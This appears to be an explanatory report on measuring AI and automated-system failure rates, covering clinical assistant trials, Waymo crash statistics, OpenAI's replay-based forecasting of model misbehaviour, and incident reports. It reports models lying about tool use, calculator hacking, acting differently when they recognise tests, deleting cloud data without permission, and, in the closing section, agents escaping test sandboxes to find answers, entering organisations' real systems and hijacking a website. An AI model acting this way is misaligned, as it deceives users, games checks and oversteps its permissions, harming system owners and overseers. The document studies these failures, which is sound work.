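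In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the assistant. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI paid for it and took part in the analysis and reporting. OpenAI also selected the 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. These physicians knew nothing about the assistant and could not tell which group a visit came from.

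Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also report that the assistant prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together, the two treatment figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The physicians weren't told which group each visit came from, which protects against favouritism. But they saw only the written notes, and the assistant encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so a clinician who gave the same care but recorded it more fully could appear to make fewer errors. Agreement between physicians who rated the same visit was only fair. When AI models graded the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. The researchers suggest that this may be because an AI model had also checked the notes during the visit.

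It is unclear whether the better notes improved patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the assistant group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered these calls.

A later trial of nearly the same assistant made patients' health its main outcome and used assessors who were more independent. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the assistant, judged which patients had experienced treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the assistant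 but had no role in the study.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the assistant, so the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

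### Why a null result need not mean low capability

Both Penda studies measured what happened when particular clinicians had access to the assistant. The results depended on the quality of the advice, whether clinicians followed it, and whether following it changed the patient's outcome.

In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves.

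Suppose 10% of visits involve a serious mistake, the assistant correctly flags 90% of these mistakes, and one uncorrected mistake in 20 leads to treatment failure. If clinicians correct every flagged mistake, the assistant prevents 4.5 failures per 1,000 visits (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05). If they correct only a fifth of them, it prevents 0.9, even though its advice is equally good. The trial would probably have missed either effect, because its designers chose a sample large enough to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. According to Bilal Mateen, another co-author, detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

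The earlier study shows how much users can matter. In its first month, the group using the assistant made only 4% fewer treatment errors, which could have been chance. Penda then made the assistant faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the following weeks, with the same underlying model, the reduction was 13%.

The same reasoning applies to METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the same projects, could often get the core of a task right, though the agents left out tests or documentation. The model could do part of the work even though access to AI slowed the programmers down.

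A successful trial doesn't show what the model could do alone. Agweyu's panel judged about 4% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians were free to reject any alert. An automated system that acted on every alert might have done more good or more harm than the assistant.

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the users' by recording its advice even when nobody sees it. Penda did this in the earlier study by running the assistant silently for clinicians in the control group. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and was still about 40% among those who could not. The alerts pointed to problems that clinicians could fix but at first mostly did not.

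## Calculating failure rates from real use

Some failures, like those in the later Penda trial, are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to measure precisely. A chatbot's dangerous answers or a driverless car's serious crashes may be much rarer. Evidence about such failures comes from counting them over a large amount of real use and dividing by that amount.

Waymo is the best worked example because it publishes data on both its crashes and its mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note that other companies with highly automated cars release little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires them to.

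### Defining and counting the failures

The first step is to decide what counts as a failure. For years, US rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, while police records of human crashes leave out most scrapes. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read 736 reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159. Comparing all 736 with police records would have inflated the driverless cars' crash count more than fourfold.

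The next step is to count each failure once. Companies often filed several reports on the same crash, so the institute's researchers first reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driver.

Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was reportedly hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The rate over those miles was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which implies about 182 crashes.

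The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of crashes. If crashes are independent, the standard error of a count is about its square root, so the 95% interval here is 182 ± 1.96 × √182, or about 156 to 208 crashes. That is 0.57 to 0.77 crashes per million miles. The human rate that Waymo uses for comparison is 3.77, so Waymo's injury crash rate was 82% lower, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 85%. Errors in the human rate could change the result by more than that.

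### When there have been no failures

The square-root method does not work for a count of zero, because it would give an interval of zero width. Suppose a company reviews 100,000 conversations with its chatbot and finds no dangerous advice. If each conversation has a chance p of containing some, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

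p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is 3 in 100,000. A chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day could therefore still give dangerous advice in up to 300 of them. One failure in the sample would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to 6.3/n.

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent, that they resemble future use, and that the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only one dangerous answer in five, the limit rises to 15 in 100,000.

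*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death (3 / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

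Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If their true death rate is lower than the human rate H by a proportion A, the miles needed are roughly:

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H)

The two numbers in the first bracket set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. If the cars are 20% safer, a test based on deaths needs about 11 billion miles of driving. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries needs only 161 million miles.

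Kalra and Paddock's formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For cars that are 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, but even with no deaths, it would take 275 million miles to show that the cars are no worse. An exact calculation is necessary when so few deaths are expected.

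Waymo's total is now close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and the national death rate may not be the right comparison for the roads Waymo drives on. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately and includes them in a category of serious injury or worse.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, but that is too few miles to show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

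### Choosing the human comparison

Waymo calculates the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves both of them. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

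Waymo also allows for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which make up 32% of the total according to a national study. It divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ from city to city.

The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with the human rate for that same mix, which is 4.8. A fleet with a rate of 2.4 would be 14% lower than the human average for the city, but 50% lower than the rate for people driving in the same places. Waymo does this calculation for small areas of each city.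 It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data comes as an annual average.

Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The latest paper listed on Waymo's safety page appeared in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total.

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They removed the driverless crashes that they thought people would not have reported, rather than adjusting for unreported human crashes. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

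The two studies agree on the reduction in injury crashes but not on the rates behind it:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all areas, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, all areas, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| IIHS, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |

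Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times the institute's. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Location probably explains much of the rest, since the institute used an average for the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Both rates in a comparison have to come from the same method, because a reader who took Waymo's crash rate from one study and the human rate from the other would get a reduction of only 47% in San Francisco (1 − 0.67 / 1.27).

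For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the institute found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable might be the reason. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but was based on two crashes.

### Criticisms of the comparison

One objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Suppose these drivers cover 5% of the miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the rate for everyone else (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10). A fleet with a crash rate 82% below the average would be 74% below the rate for everyone else.

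Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars change the current situation, and that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study does not settle the question about impaired drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

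Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. This is a rough estimate, since Jang's data come from a different period and include other operators.

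Waymo points out that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers. The airbag figure is the better answer to the objection about empty cars, because an empty seat cannot lower it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may be poor evidence of how today's cars perform. Waymo replies that recent driving makes up most of its data and that dividing the miles by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so more than 80% of the total is from 2025 and 2026. This reduces the concern about very old software, but an average over 18 months can still hide a recent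 decline in safety.

Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff can help when a car gets into difficulty. Waymo says these staff give the car information about unusual situations. The crash rate therefore measures the whole service, including its staff, and is weaker evidence about what the software could do without them. The rate also may not apply elsewhere, because the cars in Waymo's data drove only on urban roads that the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

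### Breaking the rate down

An overall rate combines minor injuries with deaths and easy roads with hard ones. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number, given a count of 3, is 0.6 to 8.8, and the upper end is still 85% below the human figure. Waymo adds a crash to this category only after a police report confirms the severity, so late reports could raise the count.

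Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in three areas, because it had none there. The rule of three shows how much each zero is worth:

| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's true rate is very probably at least 70% lower than the human rate. In Austin, it could be only slightly lower. In Atlanta, it could be higher than the human rate, although the published reduction is the same 100%.

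Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 in which one vehicle hit another from behind, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. These rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and its cars may seldom cause them. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, another driver hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit the other vehicle twice.

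### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 six days earlier. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had suspended freeway rides and made changes, then gradually resumed the rides from late July. The department called the problem an "imminent hazard to public safety." *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department also cited "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused driverless freeway rides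 in its other markets.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure. That comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes with injuries, so a car that drives into a closure without injuring anyone does not affect it.

Even if the comparison had included these roads and some of the cars had crashed there, the average might barely have changed. Suppose one mile in every 100,000 runs through a closure, and the cars crash there at 1,000 times their usual rate. The overall rate would rise by only about 1%, from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, even though workers in the closure would face much greater danger than passengers elsewhere. To detect that danger, regulators would need to count the closures the cars encountered and calculate the share they entered.

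A fleet's failures may also be less independent than those of human drivers. When a person misreads a row of cones, it usually affects one car, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, as three Waymo cars did at one closure. If failures always came in groups of three, 182 failures would provide as much information as about 61 independent ones, and the confidence interval would be √3, or about 1.7, times as wide.

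### The missing unit for chatbots and agents

Miles are a good unit for driving failure rates because people and driverless cars both drive them, governments already estimate them for human drivers, and odometers measure them the same way for every company. Chatbots and agents have no agreed equivalent. Between them, Anthropic and OpenRouter count sessions, tool calls, requests and tokens. A conversation may be one question or a day's work, so the same failure rate per conversation can mean different things in different products.

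Counting failures per tool call can also make an inefficient agent look more reliable. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 jobs and damage the user's files in 20 of them. The first makes 20 tool calls per job and the second makes 100. Both fail in 2% of jobs, but the first has 10 failures per 10,000 tool calls and the second has 2. Counting failures per job avoids this, but a developer must then decide where one job ends and the next begins, and a long job offers more chances to fail than a short one. Weighting jobs by the hours a skilled person would need, as METR does when it measures time horizons, would account for their length, but those hours are estimates.

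An AI system's failure rate can be compared with a human one if it uses a unit that also applies to people. The Penda studies could count errors per patient visit because clinicians see patients with or without an AI assistant. The rate for a particular danger should be calculated only from uses in which that danger could arise. Five harmful answers about drug doses in 10 million conversations is a rate of one in two million. If only 20,000 of those conversations were about doses, the rate that matters to a patient is one in 4,000.

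When a developer publishes failures without saying how much its system was used, readers can still compare what kinds of failure occur. Jang did this for driverless cars to include companies that do not release their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Readers could also compare two chatbots by, for example, the share of their known failures that involve medical advice. But a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer medical failures, because the share also shrinks when a chatbot fails more often at other things.

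## Forecasting deployment failures from replayed conversations

Developers can calculate a failure rate from real use only after users have run into the failures. In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for forecasting such rates before a release. It replays past user conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves. After the release, OpenAI counts the same misbehaviour in real conversations to test whether the evaluation predicted behaviour in use. The method measures misbehaviour, such as false claims of finished work, but not how well a model does its tasks.

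### How the simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests an unreleased model on past conversations. OpenAI randomly samples messages that users recently sent to its current model, along with the conversation before each one. It removes the current model's reply and everything after it, then has the unreleased model write a new reply. For example, if a user asked ChatGPT to look up three train fares and add them together, the new model would receive the conversation up to and including that request and answer it.

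An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before. For each known kind, a model grader with fixed instructions labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast rate. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the rate it finds with the forecast. The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, because early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

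Using the same grader for the simulation and for real use makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If 100 in every 100,000 replies contain a lie in both settings and the grader detects only half of them, it will report a rate of 50 per 100,000 in both, and the forecast will look perfect although the true rate is twice as high.

### From misbehaviour to capability

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) suggests that the method could simulate "any deployment-time model property". A developer could, for example, replay old coding requests and have a grader judge whether each new reply solved the problem. This would take far fewer conversations than measuring rare misbehaviour, because success is common. At a success rate of 60%, 1,000 replies give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A kind of misbehaviour that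 occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies has about a 70% chance of not appearing in 1,000 replies.

But success is harder to judge from a single reply. A code fix may look right until someone runs it, and many tasks succeed only after the user's corrections, which the simulation leaves out. People may also bring harder work to a better model, so replaying last month's requests could overstate its success rate. OpenAI's tests covered only misbehaviour, so they do not show how large these errors would be. The categories most closely related to capability include falsely claiming to have completed a task, where the model is unreliable and also conceals the failure.

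### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period covering the releases of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded enterprise accounts, Codex, products that other companies build on the models, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat.

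The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts in March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

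The researchers first checked whether the simulation correctly predicted if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 comparisons, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

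Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model produced any on that test, so the prompts gave no prediction either way. Excluding those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

Before a release, someone reading a forecast can judge how large a change will be only from the simulation's prediction. Based on the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

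### Forecasting the rates themselves

Williams and colleagues measured the error in each forecast as a factor, dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 would be wrong by that factor. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

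A correlation that high is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. According to the published rates, assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would be the same as GPT-5.2's gives a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, and it did not. To score a forecast p against K cases in N real replies, they used:

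−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

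| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of simulation | Error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

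Common behaviours count most in the average score. The simulation forecast the rise in lies about tools better than the previous model's rates did, but it did worse on fabricated facts by almost exactly as much, and its result on calculator hacking made its average score worse overall. The simulation can therefore warn of a large change that the previous model's rates would miss, but it can also forecast a large fall that never happens.

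The simulation also gave better estimates than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This evidence is weak because the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results. With the forecasts they registered before the release, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who asks for the total of three train fares might believe that the model looked them up, when it only added some numbers. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025), writing for OpenAI, traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and reported that calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use.

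A simulation of GPT-5.1 would have revealed the problem before release, according to Williams and colleagues' retrospective test. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied an 85% drop from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, although the rate had more than tripled.

An error like this can arise because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI collected the sample. After the release, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. Any difference between that replay and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.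 The two ratios multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

Two errors in opposite directions can partly hide each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the real rate.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error on calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 there. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. More recent conversations might therefore give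 better forecasts, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

Comparing two simulations can remove an error they share. A simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is 3% lower. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate by 3% gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5. The same correction made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

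Rare failures would be hard to measure even in a better environment. OpenAI does not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to measure, because the audit has to detect them. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, which is evidence only against new behaviours with a rate above about 3 per 100,000. This limit assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking.

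### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and OpenAI reports that it has affected the results of some tests of model behaviour. Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that they are tests than invented ones do, because real people wrote the requests.

Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor its work.

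| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |

The reader's clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The first measure shows whether a model can identify a test when asked, though it may not have considered the possibility while working. The second counts only suspicions that the model writes down. On both measures, the simulation's results were close to those from real use and far from those of the conventional tests.

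Its rates were slightly lower than those in real use. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, including in real use.

Tools are a greater problem when OpenAI simulates coding agents. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that OpenAI wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only network services. To test the method on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's staff, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulator had none of the extra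 information, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When it had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated staff using it as a coding agent. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored staff's actual use, it found increases of similar size. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

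Evaluation awareness is a greater concern in the results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from a mix of models, so Astra may simply voice this suspicion more often, including in real use. Metagaming was about equally common in simulation and real use. Still, the close match for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat is weak evidence about newer models working as agents.

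OpenAI also checked whether this awareness could explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the difference, but unwritten awareness still could.

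### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their conversations without identifying details.

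Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in 19 categories with OpenAI's private figures. The estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. For the three models in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

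The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to work by agents, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background, as in the other categories. WildChat contains little work of this kind, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, so old conversations can still reveal new faults.

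An outsider can use WildChat to check a developer's figures for large discrepancies. About 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. So if an outsider's test finds 30 cases of a misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, the real rate is probably between about 3 and 330 per 100,000. A developer that reports a rate of 1 should have to explain the difference, but a reported rate of 10 would be consistent with the test. If the test finds no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit, but only for conversations like WildChat's.

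Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which makes some dishonesty harder to detect. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone may give the grader no evidence that the model was uncertain.

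WildChat also lets outsiders give different companies' models the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 conversations to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. However, both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare, dangerous behaviour that Petri tests for.

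The judge may also have favoured models from its own company, OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best, because it consists of conversations with older ones. Other developers could test this by comparing estimates from WildChat for their own models with their private records.

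## Using incident reports

Most outsiders cannot replay users' conversations with a developer's AI system or count how often the system fails in real use. They learn about failures one at a time, from incident reports. Some reports are mandatory and go to an authority. Developers publish others voluntarily, and databases compile more from the news. Each of these sources leaves out some failures that the others include.

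### How failures come to light

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, and the models had left an isolated test environment to look for the test's answers.

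Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an internet connection open. The earliest happened in April. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account on July 30.

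Voluntary disclosures can be quick and detailed, but only if the developer finds the failure and decides to publish it. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a communally edited German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026), Reuters first reported the episode, drawing on a research publication and two people familiar with it. OpenAI acknowledged it in September and said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

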